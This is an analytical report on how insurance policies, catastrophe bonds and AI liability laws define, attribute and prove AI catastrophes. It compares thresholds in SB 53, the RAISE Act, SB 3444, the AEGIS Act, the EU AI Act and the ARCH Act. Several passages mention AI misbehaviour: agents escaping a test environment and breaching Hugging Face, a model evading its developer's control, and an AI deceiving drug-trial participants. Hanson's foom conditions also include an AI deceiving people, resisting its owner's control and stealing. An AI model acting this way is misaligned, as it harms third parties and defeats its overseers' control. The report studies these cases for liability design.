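# Payout Triggers for AI Catastrophe Insurance and Liability: Defining the Event, Attributing It, and Proving It

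## How insurance, liability and catastrophe bonds decide when to pay

A payout trigger is the condition in an insurance policy, bond or law that releases money or activates a special liability rule. A fire policy pays when the insured building burns. A hurricane bond can pay when the wind passes a stated speed. In 2026, insurers, lawyers and AI companies are trying to write similar conditions for harm from artificial intelligence, including disasters that kill large numbers of people. Each trigger must define the event and how it must be connected to an AI system. It must also be clear enough to apply after a disaster, when billions of dollars may be at stake and the parties have opposing interests.

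*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026) surveys the market for AI cover and what it would take to enlarge it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) led the work, and the 37 authors include people from the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon, Anthropic and OpenAI. Only the lead author, Cristian Trout, takes responsibility for every claim in it. He works for AIUC, an AI insurance startup that also maintains a safety standard for AI agents, so the company gains if insurers write more AI cover and rely on such standards. This is a reason to put less trust in the survey's growth forecasts. The conflict of interest matters less for its definitions and its accounts of policy wording, which are easier to check against other sources.

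### Who owes the money

A liability rule determines when one party must pay for another's loss. Suppose an AI system gives a hospital wrong advice about doses and patients die. The families might sue the hospital, which is the deployer (the business using the system), or the frontier developer (the company that trains the most capable general-purpose models). If they win, the court awards damages, which are money to compensate them for the harm.

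Under the ordinary rule, negligence, the families must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that the failure caused the deaths. Courts can judge care with the Hand formula, under which omitting a precaution was negligent if its cost, B, was less than p × L, where L is the loss and p is the amount by which the precaution would have reduced the probability of that loss. Under strict liability, the defendant pays if its activity caused the harm, however careful it was.

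Trout and colleagues list strict liability for certain catastrophic AI harms, modeled on nuclear power law, as one option worth exploring. Such a law would need its own trigger, because someone has to decide which harms are catastrophic enough for strict liability to apply.

### How insurance and bonds fund the debt

Liability insurance pays what the policyholder owes to other people, and usually the cost of defending the lawsuit. First-party insurance pays for the policyholder's own losses, such as a ruined database. The policyholder pays a premium, normally once a year, and the insurer promises to pay covered losses up to a limit. An exclusion is a kind of loss that the policy states it does not cover. If a company with a $50 million limit loses an $80 million lawsuit, its insurer pays $50 million and the company pays the other $30 million. If an exclusion applies, the company pays all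 $80 million.

Different kinds of policy have different triggers, so the same event can lead to a payout under one policy but not another. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the law firm Stewarts, considers how policies might apply to such an attack. A typical cyber policy pays the victim for unauthorised access to its systems, whoever or whatever gained the access. The cyber policy of the business operating the agent may cover the claim only if the facts meet the policy's definition of a "system failure", which is hard to argue when the agent was acting outside the operator's systems. The operator's errors-and-omissions policy, which covers professional mistakes, generally requires an alleged wrongful act by the operator.

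A catastrophe bond raises the money for claims before a disaster happens. Investors buy the bond, a trust holds their principal, and they collect interest well above the market rate. If the defined disaster happens before the bond matures, some or all of the principal goes to pay claims; otherwise, the investors get it back. Because the cash is already in the trust, payment doesn't depend on the payer staying solvent after the disaster, but this security is expensive. Trout and colleagues estimate that catastrophe bonds provide about 0.5% of the cover in the cyber market.

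The trigger matters even more in a catastrophe bond than in an insurance policy, because a few lines of text determine how a fixed sum is split between the investors and the sponsor. Some triggers depend on the actual loss, while others depend on a measured quantity such as wind speed, regardless of the loss.

### The developer that cannot pay

Liability should deter harm as well as compensate for it. A developer that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to buy every precaution that costs less than the harm it averts. But no company can pay more than it has. Once damages exceed its assets, a larger disaster costs its owners nothing extra, so the prospect of larger damages gives them no further reason to take care. Economists call such a defendant judgment-proof.

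Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, illustrates the gap. When it filed to go public in October 2026, it had about $131 billion on hand, by the blogger thezvi's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That is closer to what victims could collect quickly. The owners had more to lose, since the company's expected value was above $1 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. By comparison, Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that COVID-19 caused more than $10 trillion in direct health-related losses in the United States alone.

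If an AI disaster would cost $10 trillion, a precaution that lowers its yearly probability by 0.1 percentage points saves society an average of $10 billion a year. The owners can lose at most $1 trillion, so it saves them an average of $1 billion a year. If the precaution costs $5 billion a year, society should want it, but the owners should refuse it if they consider only money. Where Δp is the drop in probability, L the loss and A what the owners have at stake, society gains Δp × L and the owners gain Δp × min(L, A). These gains are equal for losses up to A, and the gap between them grows as losses rise above A.

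The arithmetic shows that damages alone are a weak deterrent against the largest disasters. The calculation excludes regulation, reputation and conscience, which also restrain developers.

Insurance can partly fix this. An insurer that would have to pay for losses beyond the developer's own means will want a premium that reflects the risk, so the developer pays for the risk in advance each year and can pay less by being safer. This works only if the developer buys the cover and the premium falls when it takes more care. Unless a law or a customer requires cover, the developer has little reason to insure against a debt it would never pay. If the premium doesn't fall with greater care, insurance can make matters worse, because a policyholder that no longer bears its losses may take more risks, a tendency insurers call moral hazard.

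Another remedy in the survey by Trout and colleagues is residual liability. If a disaster would bankrupt the developer at fault, the rest of the industry owes the damages that developer can't pay, which gives each company a reason to watch its rivals. This remedy also needs a trigger, which is contentious because it would make companies that did nothing wrong pay.

### The market in late 2026

The AI-specific insurance on sale has low payout limits. Munich Re, a large reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers), offers a policy that covers errors by AI models for up to $50 million, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal story republished by Hindustan Times. Trout and colleagues also give $50 million as the highest limit available in a standalone policy, and judge that the largest business users will want 10 to 100 times as much.

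Developers need even more cover. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic paid a $1.5 billion copyright settlement which its insurance did not fully cover. Matching that settlement, which involved no deaths, would take thirty $50 million policies. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that the biggest AI companies would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover, but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

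Anthropic has told investors much the same, warning in its filing that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. In a passage quoted by the National Law Review, it adds that the market for AI-specific risks is "nascent and evolving" and that it may be unable to get some kinds of cover on reasonable terms or at all. The warning is weak evidence that such an incident is likely, because companies selling shares routinely list every risk they can think of. It is stronger evidence about insurers' capacity, because insurers and brokers agree with it.

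Trout and colleagues are more hopeful about mid-sized losses. They think private insurers could absorb a catastrophe in the low tens of billions of dollars, though with strain, and could offer AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry coordinates. This is one of the forecasts to discount. Even they think governments would have to carry most of the cost of a much larger catastrophe.

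Insurers keep these limits low partly because of accumulation risk, the risk that one cause produces losses under many policies at once. House fires in different towns are mostly independent, so an insurer can predict the yearly total. But three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, and a defect in one model could hit thousands of policyholders in the same week. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies five ways AI could cause such losses across different kinds of insurance.

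Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk sits in older policies that neither include nor exclude it, which insurers call silent cover. Insurers did not price this risk, and they won't know whether the policies pay for it until someone makes a claim.

Insurers have begun to exclude AI risks from liability policies. In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a part of the data company Verisk that writes standard policy forms for the American market, published a set of generative-AI exclusions for use from January 2026. They apply to commercial general liability insurance, which most businesses rely on when they injure a member of the public or damage someone's property. The broadest form, CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) arising out of generative AI. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury,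 and CG 35 08 applies to injury and damage from a business's products and finished work. Some insurers have written broader exclusions of their own. Berkley has what it calls an "absolute" exclusion for several specialist lines, and the National Law Review warned in July 2026 that this exclusion may cover claims over almost any use, development or failure of AI.

Insurers moved quickly to file the forms with regulators. By April 2026, Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Berkshire Hathaway and W.R. Berkley had all filed to adopt the ISO forms or equivalents, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). The most often quoted figure, 2,369 exclusions across 49 states, comes from Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance to contractors. It searched filings with state regulators and found 4,078 records of AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026, in the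 District of Columbia and every state except Minnesota, of which 2,369 were already in force, according to Rosanes in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*.

A record in force means that an insurer may use the exclusion in that state, but it doesn't show how many policies include it. AIG, for example, says it adopts ISO's standard forms automatically, and the Journal describes both AIG and Chubb as having the option to use the exclusions in future. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* calls the rollout so far limited. However, the search left out most insurers that operate without state approval of their forms, and exclusions are probably common among them too. It is unknown how many businesses have lost cover.

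Brokers, who negotiate for insurance buyers, oppose AI exclusions. The head of insurance broking at Marsh, the largest broker, wrote to leading insurers in October 2026 that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and lead to more disputes, and said that Marsh would steer clients away from insurers that excluded it.

A few insurers are writing their own AI triggers. From January 2027, Cowbell will sell small and medium-sized American businesses a policy triggered by a defined "AI Incident". According to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*, the policy is meant for cases where a system exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval, exposes data or produces inaccurate or unsafe output. Beazley has added cover for regulatory penalties and for voluntary shutdowns of AI systems (Recamara, 2026, *Beazley launches cover for AI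 shutdowns, regulatory penalties*). A voluntary shutdown is an odd thing to insure because the policyholder decides when it happens, so the conditions under which a shutdown qualifies for payment are critical.

These products have no common definition of AI. Bloomberg Law found that some cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, and that others exclude "black-box" systems whose behaviour the policyholder cannot explain. The black-box exclusion could remove most of the cover, since even developers cannot fully explain what their models do.

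### Why the trigger is hard to write

Martin Eling, of the Institute of Insurance Economics at the University of St. Gallen, has tried to sort AI risks by how insurable they are. According to Homeland Security Newswire's summary, *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*, operational errors with clear causes and limited losses look manageable, while failures that hit many organisations together, losses where responsibility is unclear, and extreme scenarios with little precedent are much harder to insure. An AI catastrophe could easily combine all three. More capital would help insurers cover a large loss, but it would not resolve unclear responsibility, which is a matter of wording and proof.

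A good trigger must be observable, meaning that both sides can tell soon after the event, from a record they both accept, whether it has happened. It must be attributable, meaning that someone can prove the link between the harm and the cause named in the contract, here a particular AI system. It must be hard to manipulate for anyone who gains or loses from the payout. It must also be closely tied to loss, so that the contract pays only when people suffer a covered harm. Insurers call the chance of a mismatch between payout and loss basis risk.

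A hurricane bond might pay $100 million if a public weather service records a sustained wind of 130 miles an hour at a named station. Anyone can check the figure within hours, and the bond's sponsor cannot affect the wind speed. Attribution rarely matters because payment depends on the wind, not on anyone's conduct. The main weakness is that the payout may not match the loss, since the bond pays nothing if a storm with slower winds floods a city.

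A trigger defined as "an AI-caused catastrophe" has the opposite strengths and weaknesses to one based on wind speed. It is closely tied to loss by definition, but counting the dead and adding up the damage may take years. Showing that the catastrophe was "AI-caused" also requires a finding about what a model did and whether the harm would have happened without it. Trout and colleagues point out that telling a model's error from a customer's faulty set-up is often impossible without proper technical logs. The developer, a party to the dispute, may well hold those logs.

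Fixing one weakness in a trigger tends to create another. A clause that pays when a large model provider's service fails for twelve hours would be nearly as easy to verify as one based on wind speed. But the provider can switch off its own service, and the clause would not cover a pandemic engineered with a model's help, which would leave the service running. A clause that requires a court to find causation is harder to manipulate, but may pay years after the victims needed the money. It is also unclear which way a developer would want to manipulate a trigger, because a developer with catastrophe cover wants the trigger met, but wants it unmet if the same wording determines its strict liability for catastrophes. In either case, the developer may hold the evidence needed to decide whether the trigger was met.

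## What amount and kind of harm counts as a catastrophe

Lawmakers have written several definitions of an AI catastrophe, mostly to specify what developers must plan for and report. Few of these definitions determine who pays for the harm. Anyone drafting a catastrophe bond or a liability rule will still be tempted to borrow them, because they are short, public and familiar to the companies concerned. Most set a catastrophe threshold, the number of casualties or amount of damage above which an event counts as a catastrophe. They also limit the kind of harm, and some require it to come from a single incident.

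### The legal texts and their status

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and several later texts copy it. The law requires frontier developers to report serious incidents to the state, and the largest must also publish safety plans. The copy archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to property losses above $1 billion, in a single incident. This causal test has problems of its own. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; escaped the control of its developer or user; or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if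 a person did it.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act set a higher threshold of 100 deaths, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The final version adopts California's figures and most of its wording. The governor signed it on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. One difference, in the text quoted by Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), is that a model's escape from control counts only if it "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". This condition is circular because it is part of the definition of catastrophic risk.

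The Illinois General Assembly's bill SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would instead protect developers from liability for "critical harm". The bill defines this as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage to property rights, that a frontier model caused or "materially enabled". The harm must come through one of the same four types of weapon, or through unsupervised conduct by the model that would be a crime if a human did it. OpenAI backed the bill, but experts told Fortune (2026) in April that it was unlikely to pass. It returned to the Assignments committee on 22 May after repeated deadline extensions, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* page (2026). Illinois enacted a different bill, SB 315, which follows the California and New York laws, according to WTTW's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims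 to Mitigate Risks* (2026).

Anthropic has drafted a federal bill, the AEGIS Act, which would let the government block a model that poses a foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe. Its harm thresholds are the same as California's, but it lists fewer causes: a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. In early November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) described the bill as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals in Congress.

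The European Union's AI Act sets a much lower threshold. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report any "serious incident", and a single death qualifies. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* lists the other grounds: serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

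None of these texts imposes strict liability. The closest thing to a finished draft of a strict liability law is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act), a model bill that the nonprofit published in July 2026 for states to adopt.

| Text | Status, early December 2026 | Casualties | Money | Single incident? | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | Over $1 billion | Yes | Planning and reporting |
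| RAISE Act (New York) | In force from 1 January 2027 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | Over $1 billion | Yes | Planning and reporting |
| SB 3444 (Illinois) | Stalled in committee | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | $1 billion or more | Not stated | Immunity from liability |
| AEGIS Act (federal) | Private draft | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | Over $1 billion | Not reported | Court order halting a model |
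| EU AI Act | In force | One death, or serious harm to one person's health | "Serious harm", no figure | Each incident counts alone | Reporting |
| ARCH Act | Model bill | 100 deaths, or 500 substantial injuries | Over $1 billion | No, adds up twelve months | Strict liability |

### The size of the loss

SB 53 counts deaths and serious injuries together, so 51 broken legs count the same as 51 deaths. Because the ARCH Act counts them separately, an attack that killed 99 people and injured 499 would meet neither of its thresholds.

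California's legislators did not explain in SB 53's opening findings why they set the casualty figure at 50. An earlier draft used 100, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The casualty and damage figures are at least roughly in proportion. American regulators value preventing one death at about $13 million, which makes 50 deaths equivalent to $650 million and 100 deaths to $1.3 billion. SB 53 requires a yearly review of which models and developers it covers, but not of the casualty or damage figures.

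Insurers use the word "catastrophe" for much smaller losses, often in the hundreds of millions of dollars. They care less about the size of a disaster than about accumulation risk, the risk that one event will cause losses for many policyholders at once. If a faulty model cost 2,000 policyholders $150,000 each, the $300 million total would be a catastrophe for a small AI insurer, but a bond that used SB 53's $1 billion threshold would not pay out.

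A threshold can depend on what the responsible company can afford. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, works out the details of residual liability, under which the other frontier developers owe whatever the one at fault can't pay. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it is, estimated from factors such as its computing power and AI revenue. He models this on state guaranty funds, which step in when an insurer becomes insolvent.

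This threshold depends on how much the responsible company can pay. Friedman puts the damage from Hurricane Katrina at $125 billion. An AI disaster of that size would fall just within the $131 billion that Anthropic had on hand when it filed to go public, so its rivals would owe nothing. If a developer with $20 billion caused the same disaster, the others would owe the remaining $105 billion. That is sensible if the purpose is to fill a gap in compensation, but it makes the trigger hard to predict. Ability to pay could mean the company's cash or its sale value, which for Anthropic differ by a factor of about eight. The share price would also collapse after a disaster, just when someone had to measure it. And a company can lower its ability to pay by distributing cash to shareholders or keeping assets in affiliates.

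Friedman sees a different problem with waiting for insolvency. The failing company might be the one best placed to prevent further harm, and a less careful rival or a foreign competitor might buy what was left. He therefore considers other triggers: a fixed sum, a percentage of the company's capacity, or a decision by a public authority. A fixed sum is the easiest to verify, but it would make rivals pay while the company at fault still had money, which weakens that company's reason to take care. Friedman would offset this by, for example, treating the rivals' payments as loans that the company at fault must repay.

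### The kind of harm

The amount of money lost is a poor test of catastrophe on its own. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement exceeded the damage threshold in SB 53, which counts intangible property, but few people would call it a catastrophe. SB 53 excludes it by also listing which causes of harm qualify.

The same list excludes some events that most people would call catastrophes. Suppose a model gives hospitals wrong advice about doses and 200 patients die. The model didn't build a weapon or escape anyone's control, and its errors aren't murder or assault, so SB 53 probably wouldn't count the deaths even if they all came from one incident. SB 3444 might, because its list includes crimes of recklessness and negligence. The ARCH Act would, because its only restriction on the cause is that a model must have caused the harm. The AEGIS Act would not. SB 53 also excludes risks from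 lawful federal government activity, which would rule out many military disasters.

Definitions of property vary just as much. SB 53 covers tangible and intangible property, so destroyed data could count. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the EU's "serious harm to property" appears to mean harm to physical objects, which would leave out most cyberattacks. The European Commission has tried to close this gap with guidelines that treat serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines do not bind companies or courts. The standard American general liability policy covers physical injury to tangible property and the loss of its use, and it excludes electronic data from its definition of tangible property. A $2 billion loss of data caused by a developer could therefore be a catastrophe under SB 53, a disputed case under the EU Act, and not property damage under the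 developer's own insurance.

Definitions also depend on which model caused the harm. SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The Institute for Law & AI points out that public data does not confirm whether the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was that large, and expects smaller models to overtake today's best ones soon. Training compute is a reasonable way to decide which companies must file reports, but a bad condition for compensation, because victims suffer the same harm whether the model used 9 × 10^25 operations or 2 × 10^26.

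### One event or several

When many losses have a common origin, someone has to decide whether to add them together. Insurers call this aggregation, and the best-known dispute over it arose from the attacks on the World Trade Center.

Larry Silverstein's company leased the World Trade Center in July 2001 and arranged about $3.5 billion of property cover "per occurrence" from some two dozen insurers. On 11 September, two aircraft hit the towers about a quarter of an hour apart, as part of one plan. The insurers owed up to $3.5 billion if that was one occurrence and up to $7 billion if it was two. Most of the insurers had not yet issued final policies, so the courts also had to establish which wording each had agreed to.

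Nobody disputed what had happened in the 2001 attacks on the World Trade Center, but billions of dollars in insurance depended on how one sentence of a form defined an "occurrence." A form from the broker Willis defined it as all losses attributable to one cause or one series of similar causes. A federal appeals court held in 2003 that the attacks were a single occurrence under that definition. Another form, from the insurer Travelers, did not define the word. In 2004 a jury decided that most of the insurers before it had agreed to the Willis form, and a second jury found that nine others faced two occurrences. Larry Silverstein, the leaseholder, and his insurers settled the last claims in 2007, for a total of about $4.55 billion.

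SB 53 uses the term "single incident" without defining it. MultiState described an earlier draft that used "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which would have made it easier to add up harm from a long campaign of attacks. A court could infer from the deletion that legislators wanted the narrower meaning.

AI makes the ambiguity worse. If an update to a widely used model introduces a defect and 3,000 businesses lose money over the next month, the losses could count as one occurrence, based on their shared cause, or as 3,000, based on the separate failures. Which count a policyholder prefers depends on the policy's terms and the size of the losses. Say a supplier is liable to all those businesses under a policy with a $1 million deductible and a $50 million limit, both per occurrence. If each business lost $500,000, the supplier would want the losses treated as one occurrence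 so that it could collect $50 million, since each loss alone would fall below the deductible. If instead 40 businesses had each lost $30 million, it would want 40 occurrences so that it could collect $29 million on each, or $1.16 billion in total, unless the policy also had a yearly limit.

Reinsurance contracts for storms often avoid this argument with an hours clause, which treats all the damage within a stated period, commonly 72 hours, as one event. The ARCH Act similarly adds up all the deaths caused by one developer's models in any twelve months, whether or not they have anything else in common. This is easier to apply than "single incident", but bigger companies reach the threshold sooner. A developer with a billion users could pass 100 deaths even if its product is safer than that of a rival with a million users.

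### Risk and realised harm

SB 53 and the RAISE Act define a catastrophic *risk*, which can exist without anyone being hurt, and this suits laws about planning. The AEGIS Act also covers risk, but requires it to be imminent because the consequence is a court order against a product. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in proposals of 30 November. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he would let the government block training or use when a model's capabilities pass set limits without matching progress in safeguards. That condition could be met before anyone foresees a particular disaster.

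A payout trigger can't simply copy a definition of risk, because compensation requires an actual loss. The closest equivalent to a trigger in SB 53 is the "critical safety incident", which developers must report within 15 days. One of its four categories is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. It is unclear whether the harm itself must reach 50 casualties or $1 billion, or whether a smaller harm from a risk of that size is enough. The Institute for Law & AI reads it as requiring the full amount. The ambiguity matters little for a report to a state agency, but if a $5 billion bond used the same wording, investors and the sponsor would spend years litigating it.

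### When a developer wants the event to count

SB 3444 and the ARCH Act would both make the size of a disaster decisive, but with opposite results. Under SB 3444, a developer would owe nothing for a critical harm, even if it had been negligent, as long as it hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol, followed it before release, and published a transparency report. Ordinary law would still apply to smaller harms.

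Suppose a developer's carelessness leads a model to take part in an attack that kills 99 people, and courts award $10 million for each death. The developer owes $990 million. If a hundredth person dies, the event becomes a critical harm and the developer owes nothing. The developer's lawyers would then have to argue that the model caused or enabled that death, while the families' lawyers would argue that the victim died of something else.

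The ARCH Act would reverse the parties' positions. Families relying on negligence would have to prove that the developer was careless if there were fewer than 100 deaths, but from 100 deaths the developer would be liable however careful it was. The developer would therefore want a low death count, a narrow reading of "caused" and, if possible, uninformative logs. If one attack killed people in two states that had each adopted a different one of the two bills, the developer would want to win opposite arguments about the same evidence.

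So drafters can't simply move a definition of catastrophe from one law to another, because its legal consequences change how parties behave. A developer that would volunteer its records under an immunity rule has a strong reason to delay releasing them under strict liability. Drafters can reduce the problem by making the legal consequence grow gradually with the harm, so that nobody gains or loses a billion dollars over a single death. They can also leave ordinary liability unchanged. InfoCom reports that under Amodei's proposals, companies would stay liable for the harm they cause even if they had complied with the new safety rules.

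### Chatbot deaths, a market crash and a pandemic

Suppose that 3,000 people die in one year, each in a separate incident, after a chatbot encouraged them to harm themselves. SB 53 and the RAISE Act would not count this as a catastrophe, because no single incident killed more than 50 people and the conduct probably isn't on their lists of covered conduct. Under the EU Act, each death could be a serious incident. The ARCH Act would count the deaths together and impose strict liability if the families could prove that the chatbot caused at least 100 of them. SB 3444 has no single-incident requirement, and encouraging suicide is a crime in many places, so a developer that had published the required documents could argue that the deaths together were a critical harm and that it owed nothing for any of them. The deaths would probably not meet Friedman's threshold, because at $10 million a death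 the total would be $30 billion, which a large developer could pay.

Suppose that trading agents built on one model all sell at once and share prices fall by a tenth, erasing trillions of dollars of value without any hacking or physical damage. SB 53 would probably not count the crash, because lawful selling is not on its list of causes. SB 3444 might count it, since "rights in property" could include shares, but only if the agents' conduct would be a crime such as market manipulation. The ARCH Act separately covers disruption of assets vital to a state's economic stability and sets no dollar threshold for it, so a crash that froze an exchange might qualify. It would be better for a drafter to exclude falls in share prices altogether. Prices drop by large amounts for many reasons and often recover, and if these losses counted, most large market moves could meet a $1 billion threshold.

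The third case is a pandemic from a pathogen that someone engineered with a model's help. All the American texts were written with something like this in mind. Slow counting would matter little for their thresholds of 50 or 100 deaths, which would be passed long before the final toll was known. It matters more for a payment that rises with the toll. The World Health Organization estimated in 2022 that the COVID-19 pandemic had led to about 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, while countries had reported 5.4 million. A bond that paid in full at 10 million deaths would have done so on the WHO estimate but not on the reported count. Its terms would need to name the statistic, the agency that publishes it and the date after which revisions no longer matter.

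SB 53 would also be hard to apply in this case because it excludes risks from information that was already publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. The developer would argue that the attackers could have found the same instructions in journals, and that dispute could last longer than the pandemic. Friedman's threshold would take the longest to establish, because a court must find the developer liable and assess damages before anyone knows that the developer can't pay.

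### Near misses

A threshold of 100 deaths may trigger liability too late, and the worst disasters could leave no working courts or solvent defendants. Some scholars therefore want companies to be liable for near misses, events that caused little harm but could easily have caused a catastrophe. Near misses are likely to be more common than catastrophes, and the company at fault can still pay for them.

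*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a special liability regime, inspired by nuclear power law, for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or "easily could have caused" them. The developer alone would be liable for the harm, without proof of fault, up to a cap, and would have to carry insurance. Because the definition includes near misses, a dangerous event with only a few victims would fall under the same strict rule as a disaster, so insurers would see claims and learn from them before the first catastrophe.

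The definition's weakness is the word "easily". Deaths, bills and physical damage are evidence of an actual loss, but calling an event a near miss requires a claim about what would have happened if something had gone differently, and the experts on each side can choose which detail to change. Trout suggests criteria that would reduce this speculation: sums of money, specific technical failures, types of threat such as biological weapons, and effects on particular targets such as critical infrastructure. But he does not give a finished definition, and a sum of money does not help with an event whose losses never occurred.

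In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil calls a risk uninsurable if the harm would be too large for any court to enforce compensation, with human extinction as the extreme case. He proposes that courts charge developers for such risks in advance, by adding punitive damages when an AI system causes an ordinary injury in a way that shows the developer took an uninsurable risk. The damages would be based on the expected cost of the disaster that didn't happen. In one of his examples, an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part. Their injuries are limited, but the deception suggests that the developer released a system whose aims it did not control.

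The punitive damages depend almost entirely on a probability nobody can observe. If a life is worth $10 million, the death of eight billion people costs $80 quadrillion. A one-in-a-million chance of that is worth $80 billion, and a one-in-a-hundred-million chance $800 million. No experiment could show a jury which figure was right. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, which would severely limit them in a case with a few injured patients. California and New York, among other states, do not let insurers cover punitive damages, so a developer's premium there would not reflect them. Weil's argument about incentives is strong, and I think the strongest in this group, but his trigger is the hardest to verify.

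*Foom Liability* (2023), by the economist Robin Hanson, proposes replacing the probability with a checklist. It would add extra damages for harm that resembles the early stages of "foom", slang for an AI system improving itself so quickly that nobody can stop it. The developer would owe D = (M + H) × F^N, where H is the harm, M is a fixed sum above zero, F is a multiplier greater than one, and N is how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm. The conditions are that the system was improving itself, acted as an agent, had a wide range of tasks, deceived people intentionally, had a negligently inattentive owner, changed its values greatly, fought its owner for control of itself, or stole other people's property.

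With H at $4 million, M at $1 million and F at 3, two conditions give damages of $45 million and five give $1.2 billion. This calculation doesn't require anyone to estimate the chance of extinction. But each disputed condition changes the damages by a factor of three, and some conditions are harder to prove than others. Theft leaves a record on someone else's computer. Proving that a model deceived intentionally, or that its values changed greatly, depends on how experts interpret its behaviour and internal workings, using evidence that the developer controls.

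The Institute for Law & AI has a more practical proposal, though it concerns incident reports rather than payouts. It wants California to require reports of specific events whether or not they cause harm, including theft of an unreleased model, a model getting around its developer's controls, and a cyberattack that a model carries out by itself. Three of SB 53's four categories of critical safety incident now require harm to have occurred, and the fourth depends on the developer's judgment of whether a model's deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Specific events are easier to prove than hypothetical disasters, but they are a cruder measure of danger, since a model that gets around a minor control and one that nearly shuts down a power grid would both count.

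The Institute would add a general duty to report near misses that the developer considers important. This test could work for reporting, but a payout could not depend on the opinion of a party that gains or loses from it.

California may soon widen its AI incident reporting. In November 2026 an expert panel convened by the governor recommended doing so and setting a 48-hour deadline for reports, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. More reports would give insurers the record of near misses they lack, if insurers could read the reports. SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law, and from 2027 the public will get only a yearly summary with the companies' names removed.

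## Which causal link makes a harm attributable to an AI system

A disaster can meet every threshold for deaths and financial losses and still lead to no payout, because someone must also attribute it to an AI system. Attribution requires a definition of AI, which insurers disagree about, and a causal test, which most of their policies leave to the courts.

### What counts as AI in a contract

The Insurance Services Office (ISO) exclusions apply to "generative artificial intelligence". ISO's form CG 35 08, *Exclusion* (2025), defines this as a "machine-based learning system or model" that learns from data and has "the ability to create content or responses", including text, images and code. Other insurers have borrowed a much wider definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD's *What is AI?* defines AI as any machine-based system that infers from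 its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions to meet an objective. W.R. Berkley's exclusion uses similar wording and adds a phrase about synthetic content, according to Gale in *AI definitions a challenge for liability insurers' exclusions*.

These definitions, and the European Union's version of the OECD wording, give different answers for ordinary software:

| System | ISO form | OECD wording, as in Berkley's exclusion | EU AI Act, as the European Commission reads it |
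|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot or AI agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trained model that scores job applicants | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Logistic regression that predicts loan defaults | Unclear | Probably | No, but disputed |
| Medical expert system with hand-written rules | No | Yes | Yes |

The word "responses" in the ISO form causes the unclear answers. A spam filter responds to each email by labelling it, so on a literal reading almost any machine-learning program is generative. If "responses" means only something like a chatbot's replies, the form leaves out software that sorts people or controls machines. Gale cites biased hiring and lending algorithms, which a generative-AI exclusion may not apply to. The form also doesn't distinguish a chatbot that answers and waits from an agent that plans and acts for hours. Trout and colleagues find this workable in an exclusion, but suggest that policies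 written to pay for AI losses should treat the two separately because their risks are so different.

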